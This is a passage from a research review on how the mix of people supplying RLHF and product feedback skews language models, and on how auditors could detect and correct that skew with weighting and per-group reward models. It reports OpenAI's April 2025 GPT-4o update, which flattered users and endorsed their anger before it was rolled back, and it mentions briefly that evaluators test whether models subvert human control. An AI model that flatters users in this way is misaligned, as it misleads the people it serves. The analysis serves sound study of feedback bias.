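Here η is how fast the model moves towards its users' average position, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls it back towards a neutral baseline. With the standard settings of η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, if the users' average position stayed fixed, the model would end up 83% of the way from the baseline to that position. Raising λ to 0.05 would stop it halfway.

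Over 100 steps, the models moved apart and their audiences became more partisan. The models' initial and final positions correlated at 0.974, so a model that began slightly to the left by chance usually ended up well to the left. Most of the divergence disappeared when the researchers shuffled feedback among the models without changing people's choices. Pooling the feedback also suppressed the divergence, while a tendency to return to the same model increased it.

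The result depends heavily on α. For models still near the centre, and with no loyalty to a previous choice, the equations imply that small differences grow only if

0.41 × α > 1 + λ/η

where 0.41 is the average user's distance from the centre. At the standard settings, α has to exceed about 2.9. The researchers tried to anchor α in the companion experiment, but the choices people make there don't reveal it directly. A given partisan gap could mean that people care a lot about small differences between models or a little about large ones. Depending on which gap they used and how different they assumed the models looked, α came out at 1.0, 2.0, 2.1 or 4.0.

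Only the last of these passes the threshold, and the main simulation used it, with α = 4. A small difference between models grows by about 2% a step at that value but shrinks by about 2% a step at α = 2, where the spiral never starts. With the slower η that gentler training implies, α would have to reach about 3.8 to pass the threshold. Loyalty makes divergence more likely and can be enough to cause it in a borderline market. Törnberg and colleagues say that plausible settings fall on both sides of the threshold, which seems right, so the simulation can't show whether real models are drifting apart.

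The simulation also leaves out most of what people care about when choosing a chatbot, such as price, quality and what their employer pays for. It has a fixed group of people, all of whom give feedback at every step. It also treats politics as a single dimension, although the transfer tests suggest that real models shift on some subjects and not others.

### Feedback loops in real products

Companies retrain models on the behaviour of their own users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, Meta released eight versions and tested each on a random sample of users for a week. Seven increased engagement, raising a measure of how regularly people used the characters by up to 8.8% and a measure of how much they used them by up to 19.4%.

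In one comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model on prompts from conversations with either the latest model version or older ones. Training on the newer prompts produced 10.6% more engagement on the second measure. Fresh data from current users helps a model please them, though part of the benefit may come from prompts that match the current model's typical behaviour.

At Meta, paid annotators supply the preference comparisons, and users' reactions only help to select training examples. But the conversations that annotators judge come largely from users, and Meta tries to keep that sample in line with its traffic or with preset targets. If a group of users leaves and Meta has set no target for including it, its conversations can drop out of the training data. A feedback loop can therefore work through the conversations being rated, even if the annotators stay the same.

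Nie and colleagues don't report which kinds of users stayed, and readers can't tell from the engagement figures. The measure of how much people used the characters averages only over those who used them at all, so it can rise simply because light users left. The measure of regular use can rise even when many users become less active. If half the users go from being active on 50% of days to 60%, and the other half fall from 50% to 45%, the measure rises by 5%.

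In a better-known case, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to focusing "too much on short-term feedback".

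The checks before release partly shared the problem, because if users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well on a test that counts those ratings. OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched because the numbers were positive.

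Meta's experience fits this explanation. Nie and colleagues found that people often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is saying thank you and good night, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learns to score pleasantries highly. They decided not to use it directly as a reward.

The episode is good evidence that product feedback can make a deployed model worse, but not that the rater pool changed. OpenAI blames the way it combined its signals and gives no figures on who was rating before or after. The same raters could have produced this result, since most people like compliments. The ratings that shaped the update also came from before its release, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, before the people it attracted or repelled could have had much influence on a successor.

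### Which links anyone has observed

| Link in the loop | Best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A different mix of raters produces a different model | Ali and colleagues; Törnberg and colleagues | Training experiments, with real and synthetic raters respectively |
| A model's behaviour changes which groups use it | Hashimoto and colleagues; the companion experiment on model choice | Stated intentions and choices in a study, not departures from a product |
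| Frequent users supply more of the feedback | Cooper and Zafiroglu | A survey, with a weak link |
| Repeated rounds widen the gap | Hashimoto, Zhang, Narang, Törnberg and their colleagues | Theory and simulation only |

The evidence for the second link is the weakest for language models. The choice experiment shows that partisans prefer different existing systems, but not that they respond to differences created by feedback. Törnberg and colleagues propose testing this directly by giving people the team's two trained copies without labels and seeing who picks which. A company could learn more from data it already has. It assigns new versions to users at random, so as part of monitoring the pool over time, it could count how many people from each group are still active a month later.

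Unhappy users may leave sooner, but they may also complain more before they do, an opposing effect that the retention models ignore. In the worked example, the minority falls from 40% to 36.8% of the pool after one round. If each remaining member then answered 14% more comparisons than a majority member, the minority would still supply 40% of the answers and the model wouldn't change. Morandi and Viswanathan estimate that dissatisfied users of one deployed system were over nine times as likely to submit a rating. A difference that large would far outweigh the effect of departures, at least for as long as the dissatisfied users stayed.

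## Audits that could detect the skew

An auditor's access limits what an audit can find. The skew depends both on how overrepresented a group is in the answers and on how much the groups' preferences differ, and measuring each takes different records. Auditors outside the company often have only the released model.

### With only the finished model

An outsider can ask a model survey questions and compare its answers with those of the target population.

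A mismatch between a model's answers and survey responses, like the ones Elle found, can't show that routing was the cause. A match is only weak evidence that routing caused no skew, because a skew from pretraining could have cancelled it. Surveys also measure something slightly different from preference comparisons, since a person can hold a firm view on abortion and still prefer a chatbot that says nothing about it.

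Comparing versions of one model from before and after preference training helps to rule out pretraining as the cause of a skew. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* plans such a comparison to look for a different problem. It hypothesizes that raters under sustained stress, for example from working on material about abuse or suicide, come to prefer responses that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally. A model trained on their answers should be unusually comforting about grief or loneliness but not about factual questions. Deliberately training a model for a warm tone should make it warmer on all topics.

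The audit uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories: traumatic events, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Software measures, among other things, how early the first comforting sentence comes and the ratio of comforting sentences to sentences that offer advice or resources.

The paper describes a pilot that would apply these measures to three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, but gives no results. It acknowledges that a success would show only that the measures work. The pilot can't observe how stress affects human raters, because GPT-4o supplied the preference judgments on the newly generated comparisons for Tulu.

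An auditor of routing could use this design to measure a trait that groups of raters disagree about, such as how cautious or long responses should be. If the trait changed between model versions, the auditor still couldn't tell whether the raters, their instructions or the training algorithm caused the change.

### With the answers but no rater identifiers

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) worked out what an auditor can learn from the recorded choices alone. They studied discretion, meaning raters' room to decide which response is better, and compared it to the discretion of judges, who must also weigh conflicting principles.

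The researchers took 21 principles, such as avoiding racism, being helpful and protecting free speech. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which one better followed each principle, or whether neither did. When all the principles that favour a response favour the same one, a rater who picks the other has gone against all of them. When two principles conflict, the rater's choice shows which one took priority. The researchers counted how often each principle took priority and fitted a score to each, much as the Bradley–Terry model does for responses. They could then compare how human raters, reward models and finished models rank the principles.

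Human raters chose against every principle on the list in 28.9% of such cases in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, and in 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh, because GPT-4o interpreted the principles and some raters may have read them differently. When GPT-4o also acted as the rater, it went against its own interpretations less than 1% of the time.

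On HH-RLHF, two reward models that the researchers trained ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters. A Llama-3 8B model ordered 69% of the pairs differently from the raters before it was trained with such a reward model, and 71% afterwards. An auditor who infers the raters' priorities from a finished model could therefore be badly wrong, even if the reward model had learned those priorities fairly well.

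Buyl and colleagues treat all the human raters in a dataset as one person, so their current method can't detect routing. Suppose groups A and B differed over avoiding harm as they did over caution. If each group supplied half the answers, avoiding harm would win 55% of its conflicts with being helpful, but if B supplied 80%, it would win only 40%. The ranking of the two principles would reverse although nobody's priorities had changed. Buyl and colleagues also found that no principle won every conflict in HH-RLHF, and concluded that raters make full use of their discretion, but a mixture of raters with rigid and opposite priorities would produce the same result.

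To cover routing, the study would need data on each rater's group and some pairs that several groups had judged. It could then rank the principles separately for each group. These rankings would roughly show what the groups disagree about, which the size of a preference gap doesn't show.

### With rater identifiers as well

Even if each rater is identified only by an arbitrary code number, auditors can see where a few people supply most of the answers, as in the earlier rare disease example.

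If the auditor also knows the raters' groups, they can test whether group predicts the answer on comparisons that several groups judged. They calculate the average gap between the groups' answers to the same comparison, then shuffle the group labels among the raters a thousand times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large. All of a rater's answers must get the same label in each shuffle, or one prolific rater with unusual preferences could look like a group difference.

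The result is an estimate of the gap, which the auditor can multiply by a group's excess share to estimate the skew. The estimate leaves out differences along traits that nobody recorded, and it doesn't cover people who never answered. It can also be too high if the developer sent only controversial pairs to several raters. On sites where visitors judge answers to their own prompts, there may be hardly any shared comparisons to test. PRISM's clusters of near-identical prompts don't solve this, because the models' responses to them still differed.

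An auditor can also look for cycles, which can arise when the mix of groups changes from pair to pair. This test needs no information about groups. The auditor adds up the log-odds around a triangle of three responses and checks whether the total is further from zero than chance would explain. In the X–Y–Z example the total was 2.19, and about 23 answers on each pair would be enough to detect it 80% of the time. But many datasets have only two responses to each prompt, so they contain no triangles, and 23 answers on one pair is a lot for preference data.

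Ordinary voting can also produce a cycle, so if the groups are known, the auditor should calculate the triangle separately for each one. In the example, neither group's preferences form a cycle, which points to routing. Finding no cycles is weak evidence that the routing was fair, because a constant imbalance produces none.

### With routing logs

A useful routing log records who was eligible for each comparison, who received it, and who opened, skipped or answered it. It also records which raters the company removed and why. An auditor can use the log to compare each group's share of the answers on a topic with its share of the target population.

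Comparing each group's share of the answers with its share of the population gives an upper limit on the skew from a given trait. Preference rates lie between 0% and 100%, so if a group supplies 53% of the answers and makes up 50% of the population, the imbalance can't shift the pooled signal by more than 3 percentage points. With several groups, the limit is the total excess across all the overrepresented groups. An auditor can use this limit to decide which topics to examine more closely. A large excess doesn't prove there is a skew, though, because the groups may agree.

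The limit doesn't cover selection within a group, which left the signal 13 points off in the earlier example of a half-and-half quota.

The total for a whole topic can also look nearly balanced when individual pairs are not. In the X–Y–Z example, group A supplied 75%, 75% and 25% of the answers on the three pairs, or 58% overall. An auditor who looked only at the total would find an excess of 8 points and miss the 25-point imbalances that caused the cycle. It therefore makes sense to break the counts down by kind of response too, such as long against short or cautious against bold.

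The auditor should count people as well as answers. If 12 raters supplied 5,000 answers on a topic, and the population is split evenly between two groups, chance alone will put at least nine of the 12 in the same group about 15% of the time. A chance imbalance skews the answers as much as one caused by routing, but the next 12 raters may well lean the other way.

Logs can also reveal comparisons that some groups never see. A group's absence from a single pair means little, since most pairs get few answers. If a group makes up 10% of the raters, it will be missing from five random answers 59% of the time, but from 50 random answers only 0.5% of the time. So the auditor should look for whole types of comparison with no answers from a group, and then check whether its members were ineligible, never received the task or declined it. If nobody in the group answered, the data can't show what its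 members would have said, so the developer has to ask some of them.

To compare the raters a company kept with those it removed, an auditor needs the removed raters' answers, which the company may have deleted. In the earlier screening example, where the developer's key marked the cautious response as correct, raters who passed choose the cautious response 68% of the time and those who failed choose it 31% of the time. About 25 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. The auditor should use answers from comparisons outside the screening test, because raters removed for choosing the bolder response on that test will look bold on it.

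Carelessness is the other likely explanation for a difference. But if the software shows the two responses in random order, raters who click at random will choose the cautious one about half the time, so random clicking can't explain a rate of 31%. Either the removed raters wanted something different or many of them used the same shortcut, such as picking the longer response.

### A change of raters, or a change in the raters

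Timestamps and identifiers could allow a much more direct test of the hypothesis in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If stress affects judgments, a rater's answers should drift during a session, and many raters' answers should shift together when the company changes its guidelines or the amount of distressing material suddenly rises. Answers that stay stable after controlling for topic, model version and guidelines would count against the hypothesis. Of the paper's five predictions, the one about raters themselves is that their preference for unconditional comfort grows with the amount of distressing content they have seen. Only companies and their suppliers hold the data needed to test it.

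Routing could also produce several of these patterns. Suppose the share of answers favouring the comforting response rises from 50% to 56% in the month a company switches suppliers. If the raters who worked in both months stayed at 50%, the change came from who was answering. If they also moved to 56%, then their state, their instructions or the prompts changed.

The prediction about growing exposure has a similar problem. Perhaps people who dislike comforting responses also dislike distressing conversations and quit early. Those who remain after six months would then favour comfort more than new recruits do, even if nobody has changed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* acknowledges that a causal reading requires separating exposure from changes in the tasks. To cover routing as well, the framework would need to record each rater's group and the tasks they turned down. Ideally, the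 company would also assign some distressing prompts at random.

### With control over who answers

A developer who controls which comparisons go to whom can also send some of them to people drawn at random from the target population. The difference between their answers and the routed answers to the same comparisons directly estimates the skew, including any caused by traits that nobody thought to record.

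Drawing raters at random from the existing pool is cheaper. It can detect the effect of raters choosing their topics, but not the effect of who joined the platform.

The slice works only if the people assigned to it answer. Suppose 60% of them do, and 55% of those prefer the cautious response. Depending on what the other 40% think, the true figure could be anywhere from 33% to 73%. If 90% answer and the same share prefer the cautious response, the range shrinks to about 50% to 60%. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to spend it on reminders and higher pay than on a bigger sample.

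People who didn't choose a task may also do it carelessly. Suppose 80% of both the routed raters and the population prefer a response, but a fifth of the people in the slice click at random. The slice will show 74%, and the developer will see a 6-point skew that doesn't exist. Asking both sets of raters some questions twice would help reveal careless answers.

Averaging over a topic can hide a skew. If routing raises support for the cautious response by 15 points on medical questions about adults and lowers it by 15 on questions about children, the average for medicine is unchanged. The developer also has to choose a feature to average, such as caution, because the order of responses in a pair is arbitrary.

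The slice can also serve as a test set for the reward model. Developers usually check a reward model on held-out answers from the same raters, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that this test can't detect a bias those raters share. In the running example, 40% of the routed answers and 55% of the population favour caution. A reward model that always prefers the bolder response agrees with 60% of the held-out routed answers, and one that always prefers the cautious response agrees with 40%. On the slice they score 45% and 55%, so their ranking reverses.

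Finally, the developer can give every group some of the same comparisons. This would remove the gap between younger and older people in the earlier example, who differed only in what they asked. The shared comparisons should come from every group's usual work, or the test may miss the subjects on which the groups differ. However, an engineer asked about nursing may answer without having a real opinion.

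### The cost of a random-assignment slice

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the slice and the routed answers differ. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p and q. The number of answers needed from each is approximately

answers per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling 55% from 40% takes about 170 answers per arm, but telling it from 50% takes about 1,560 because the squared difference in the denominator is nine times smaller.

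The total rises quickly if the developer tests many topics. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if there is no skew anywhere. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by 20 and test each topic at the 0.25% level, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.02:

| Rates to tell apart | Answers per arm, one test | Answers per arm, one of 20 tests | Answers per arm, all 20 topics |
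|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 40% | 170 | 320 | 6,500 |
| 55% and 45% | 390 | 740 | 14,800 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 | 2,970 | 59,400 |

Having 20 topics multiplies the number of answers by 20, and the stricter level nearly doubles that. At 50 cents an answer, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, the slice in the last row would cost about $30,000. A large company could afford that if ordinary people can answer, but physicians would cost far more.

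If the developer already has far more routed answers than slice answers, almost all the chance error comes from the slice. The slice then needs only about half as many answers, roughly 85 for the 15-point difference and 780 for the 5-point one. The developer can also reduce the number of answers it collects by starting with a small slice on every topic and enlarging it where the routing logs show the biggest imbalances.

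Clustering pushes the cost up, because the formula assumes that every answer is independent. Answers from the same person, or from people who share an employer and working conditions, tend to resemble each other. The standard correction multiplies the number of answers by

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

where n is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. If each rater gives 20 answers with a correlation of 0.05, the 1,560 answers become about 3,040. It is therefore more efficient to ask many people a few questions each. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* works through a more extreme case, in which 1,000 raters give one answer each and work in clusters of 200. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about 48 independent raters. The paper chose that correlation for illustration, and nobody has measured the real one among preference raters.

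In its follow-up, Scale AI assigned people to compare GPT-5 with 12 other models and collected 846 comparisons, or about 70 per opponent. Even with unlimited voluntary votes to compare them against, 70 answers are enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 17 points or more. The follow-up could easily have missed a moderate effect of voluntary voting on any single match-up.

### What public datasets record

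Public preference datasets rarely support more than the weaker audits. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) reports that the major ones either have one rater per item or merge several raters' answers into a single label. Either way, an auditor can't compare groups on shared items. Merging also discards real information. The paper cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples and simple error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

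HelpSteer2 originally gave only average scores, but an update added the individual ratings. Xu and colleagues want other developers to release individual ratings too, and to collect information about raters and use it to balance assignments. But another analysis they cite found that the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

If individual ratings came with raters' traits, researchers could test for group differences, but they still couldn't tell who had turned a comparison down. The French comparison site's unrated conversations come closer to showing this, but its visitors are anonymous. Researchers can use PRISM to study what people choose to talk about, but not how a commercial platform assigns work.

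### What outside evaluators may see

Since October 2026, outside evaluators have had more access to two of the leading developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic reasoned that because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, it should let outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR's team has company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

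Risk assessors with access to Anthropic's systems might well be able to look up who supplied preference comparisons, if Anthropic keeps those records where the assessors can reach them. But a supplier may hold the record of who saw a task and declined it, and access to the developer's systems wouldn't help there.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors on 16 November. Assessors may receive "training and evaluation data" if their work needs it, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Training data ordinarily includes preference comparisons, but it's unclear whether the phrase would cover assignment records.

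NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected evaluations, and transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so a request for rater records would at least become public.

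None of these evaluators has announced a study of who the raters are. The four areas in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) all concern whether models subvert human control, and Transluce is examining tests for problems such as deception. Apollo's team could end up examining the preference data to answer the plan's first question, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control, but they would not need to know which groups supplied the data.

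Even a successful audit might produce a public report that omits much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe how the redactions affected them. Under similar terms, a routing audit might report a 10-point skew on religious questions without the table that supports it. Anthropic's permitted redactions include customer data, which could cover feedback that ordinary users give inside a product.

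### Rater privacy

Rater privacy is a better reason for secrecy than commercial advantage. The logs that an informative audit needs may contain raters' politics, religion or health, along with which tasks they accepted or declined. A list of subjects someone skipped can reveal as much about them as their answers. Removing names isn't enough, because a table of raters by topic, country and profession may have a cell with only one person, whom colleagues could recognise. Raters may also fear, with some reason, that their employer will use the records to drop people who skip too much or disagree too often.

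An auditor can work inside the company's systems and export only totals. The usual privacy precaution is to hide any count of fewer than, say, ten people, but this makes a group with nine raters on a topic look the same as a group with none, a difference that is one of the main things the audit is meant to detect. The auditor could instead check the small counts privately and publish only the number of topics on which some group had no raters.

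The company could also add noise to the records. Suppose two groups are equally large, and the company deliberately records the wrong group for a random quarter of the raters. No single record is then reliable evidence about a person, but the measured gap between the groups shrinks by half, so the auditor needs about four times as many answers. For a 10-point gap, that is nearly 1,600 from each recorded group instead of 390.

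The random-assignment slice needs much less personal information than the other audits of raters. The developer may need some to draw the sample, but it can compare the two sets of answers without knowing anyone's politics or religion. If the comparison finds a skew, it won't show which people are missing, so the developer could then ask only the raters on that topic about their background, and let them refuse.

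## Correcting for unequal routing

A developer who finds a skew can sometimes correct it without collecting the data again, by counting some answers more than others. Survey researchers have done this with lopsided samples for decades. Weighting works when the developer knows what made some people more likely to answer. If the opinions themselves affected who answered, the weighted figure will look corrected but still be wrong.

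### Weighting the answers

Suppose a routing program gives one rater a 10% chance of receiving a comparison and another a 40% chance. Over many comparisons, the second rater will supply about four times as many answers as the first. The developer can correct for this by giving each answer a weight of 1 divided by the rater's chance of receiving the comparison, so the first rater's answers get a weight of 10 and the second's get 2.5. When training a reward model, the developer multiplies each answer's contribution to the training objective by its weight.

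If raters choose their own tasks, nobody knows these chances. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) describes the usual substitute, which is to estimate each person's chance of responding and weight by the inverse of that. A simpler method matches groups to population totals:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the answers

In an example with 1,000 answers comparing the cautious and bolder responses, 200 come from group A and 800 from group B. As before, 80% of group A and 30% of group B prefer the cautious response, and the target population is half A and half B.

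| Group | Answers | For caution | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted answers for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 160 | 2.5 | 500 | 400 |
| B | 800 | 240 | 0.625 | 500 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | | 1,000 | 550 |

The raw figure is 40%, and the weighted one is 55%, which is correct. The price is precision, because half of the result now depends on 200 answers. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), a study of language models' written reasoning, uses the standard approximation for this loss:

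effective number of answers = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / (200 × 2.5² + 800 × 0.625²), or 640. The 1,000 answers the developer paid for give roughly the same precision as 640 equally weighted ones.

Each pair also needs its own weights. In the X–Y–Z example, where group A's share varied between pairs, weighting each pair separately restores the three-way tie. A developer who corrected only for A's overall share of 58% would use weights of 0.86 for A and 1.2 for B on every pair. The pooled signals would then change from 65%, 65% and 28% to 61%, 61% and 23%, which would leave the cycle in place and more than double Z's lead over X in win totals.

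Weighting corrects only for the traits the developer includes in the weights. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* tests weighting in a case where the true rate was known. The rate was 50.7% across all problems but about 58% across only those a model had solved correctly. Weighting the solved problems by their number of steps lowered the second figure to 56.4%, closing only 23% of the gap. A more flexible version closed 34%. The test used problems rather than people, but a developer who weights raters by age and country should expect something similar if other traits also affected who answered.

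### When the opinion affects who answers

Weighting by group uses the people who answered to represent the members of their group who didn't. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) states that this requires everyone within a group to have the same relative chance of selection.

Now suppose the members of A who prefer the cautious response answer half as often as the rest of A. Of every 100 members, the 80 who prefer caution give only as many answers as 40 of the others would, so A's observed rate falls from 80% to 40 out of 60, or 67%. With the same shares and weights as before, the estimate is 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 30%, or 48%. This is better than the raw figure of 37%, but it still gets the majority wrong. The error can't be detected from the 1,000 answers alone, because they look exactly like answers from a population in which 67% of A prefers caution.

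Weighting can even make an estimate less accurate, according to *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024), which cites a 1998 analysis by Horowitz and Manski. Suppose A answers normally, but members of B who prefer caution answer twice as often as the rest of B, which raises B's observed rate from 30% to 46%. The raw figure is then 53%, only 2 points from the truth, because the error from unequal routing nearly cancels the error from unequal response within B. Weighting removes only the routing error, so the estimate rises to 63%.

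Very little selection of this kind is enough. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on the 2024 US presidential election, uses a formula that restates the earlier covariance formula for skew:

error = correlation between answering and preference × √((1 − f) / f) × spread of preferences

where f is the fraction of the population that answers. If 1,000 people out of a million answer, the square root is about 32. For a preference split 55 to 45 the spread is about 0.5, so a correlation of just 0.005 moves the result by 8 points.

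The survey behind that paper draws a sample matched to census data and then, after the election, weights it by how people voted. This removes the bias in vote choice, but only because the true vote is public by then. A developer has no equivalent result to weight to, and the nearest substitute is a slice of feedback tasks assigned at random.

Survey researchers have also tried to extrapolate from reluctant respondents to people who never respond. Lafférs et al. (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, use respondents' ratings of the interview as a sign of their willingness to cooperate. The correction made a substantial difference for a few questions about attitudes and almost none for most. A developer could try this with raters who answered only after several reminders, but would have to assume that people who never answer differ from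 willing raters in the same way as reluctant ones do, but to a greater degree.

### Groups that nobody asked

If group A supplied no answers, its weight would be 0.5 divided by zero. We can't infer A's rate from group B's 30%, so the population's true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) lists empty groups like this among the problems that standard corrections can't fix.

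A nearly empty group is almost as bad. With 10 answers from A and 990 from B, each of A's answers gets a weight of 50, and the 1,000 answers give an estimate only about as precise as 40 equally weighted answers would. Researchers often cap large weights to avoid this. A cap of 10 raises the effective number of answers to nearly 290, but it also lowers the estimate from 55% to 38%, which brings back most of the skew.

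A reward model might fill the gap by learning what A wants from other tasks. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) tested a version of this with HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. In the extreme case, each rater saw only the kind of prompt that matched their objective. The reward models were given each rater's objective, but all three designs scored just below 55% when predicting how raters would judge the other kind of prompt, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose as more raters saw both kinds, and a design that kept the two objectives in separate parts of the network did better than the simplest one.

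The labels for the crossed cases were synthetic, and helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more sharply than most groups' tastes do. Nurses and engineers may well agree on enough for a model to guess one group's answers from that group's answers on other tasks. But the developer couldn't check those guesses without asking some of that group's members.

### Correcting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

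Inside a product, satisfaction very likely affects who leaves a rating. Morandi and Viswanathan published a method in May 2026 that tries to model this effect directly. Software first sorts conversations by topic, and the developer knows how many interactions, ratings and positive ratings each topic has. The simplest correction weights each topic's share of positive ratings by the topic's share of all traffic, but this fails if unhappy users within a topic leave ratings more often than happy ones.

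The fuller model therefore has three unknowns for each topic: the share of good responses, the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and the chance that a dissatisfied one does. The data can't determine all three. Say a topic has 1,000 interactions, with 40 positive and 60 negative ratings. We would get exactly these counts if 40% of responses were good and everyone had a 10% chance of rating. We would also get them if 80% were good, and satisfied users rated 5% of the time and dissatisfied users 30%.

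The developer has to use outside knowledge to choose between them. The preferred version assumes that satisfied users leave a rating about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to leave one, with wide uncertainty around both figures. It assumes nothing specific about quality.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 10. They counted scores of 7 or more as good and simulated users who rated only some of the responses. In each simulated topic, dissatisfied users were between one and ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

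| Method | Estimated share of good responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 62.5% | |
| Plain average of ratings | 26.2% | |
| Topic weighting with a statistical model | 36.4% | 33% to 40% |
| Model with assumptions about who responds | 54.8% | 38% to 72% |

In all 50 runs of the simulation at this setting, the preferred model's interval contained the true share, and the topic-weighting model's interval did not.

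The preferred model's intervals contained the true value in all 50 runs partly because they were typically 40 points wide, which is far too wide to compare two similar models. All 50 runs also used the same responses and the same ten-to-one limit. The assumed 7% is the midpoint of the range from which the simulation drew satisfied users' response rates (2% to 12%), so the method's assumptions were nearly right in this test. In single runs at other limits, from one-to-one to thirty-to-one, the estimate was off by 4 to 13 points. With no difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users, it was off by 12.5 points, while the plain average was off by 2.5.

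The paper also claims that a plain average of ratings can differ from true quality by 40 to 50 points. The claim is based on the deployed system with 34% positive ratings and an estimated 83% satisfaction. Both numbers come from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a defensive publication (a document that discloses an invention so that nobody else can patent it). Its abstract gives no figures, and it shares an author with the later paper.

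According to the later paper, the 83% is a "recovered" value, so it comes from a correction, not an independent check. The paper also identifies the earlier document's core method as the topic-weighting model, which was right in none of the 50 runs. If that model produced the 83%, there is little reason to trust the figure. The two figures also imply that dissatisfied users were nine and a half times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. If that were true, the newer method's assumptions would fit badly, since they put 95% of the probability on ratios between about 0.8 and 8. Gaps above 40 points are possible (the plain average missed by 43 points in the thirty-to-one simulation), but nobody has shown one in a real product with a trustworthy measure of satisfaction.

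These methods all estimate an average, which is easier than training a model. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) deals with training on signals such as whether a user copied a response. A response that nobody copied may still have been good, and some kinds of response are more likely to get a reaction than others.

### Giving each group its own scores

Weighting repairs one combined signal. A developer can instead fit several sets of scores and decide later how to combine them. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that when the raters are a mixture of groups with different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of data or model size removes. They replace it with

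P(first response preferred, given the prompt) = sum over groups of weight(prompt) × that group's Bradley–Terry probability

A small network sets the weights based on the prompt, so one set of scores can count most for joke requests and another for chemistry questions. The method doesn't require a record of who the raters were, because it infers the groups from the answers. In a second stage, it adjusts the weights using about 50 examples for each preference, along with text that states what the user wants.

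On the RPR dataset, this method predicted 82% of choices correctly, compared with 66% for a single set of scores and 78% for a mixture with fixed weights. On HelpSteer2, it predicted 78% correctly, and both alternatives predicted 76%. When Shen and colleagues trained on a large separate dataset and tested on RPR, the method's lead over a single set of scores shrank to one percentage point.

The "groups" in these tests are criteria such as humour, clarity and scientific rigour, not people. The researchers built the data by mixing ratings on each criterion. So the results show that the method can separate mixed criteria, but not that it can identify the nurses and engineers in a pool of raters.

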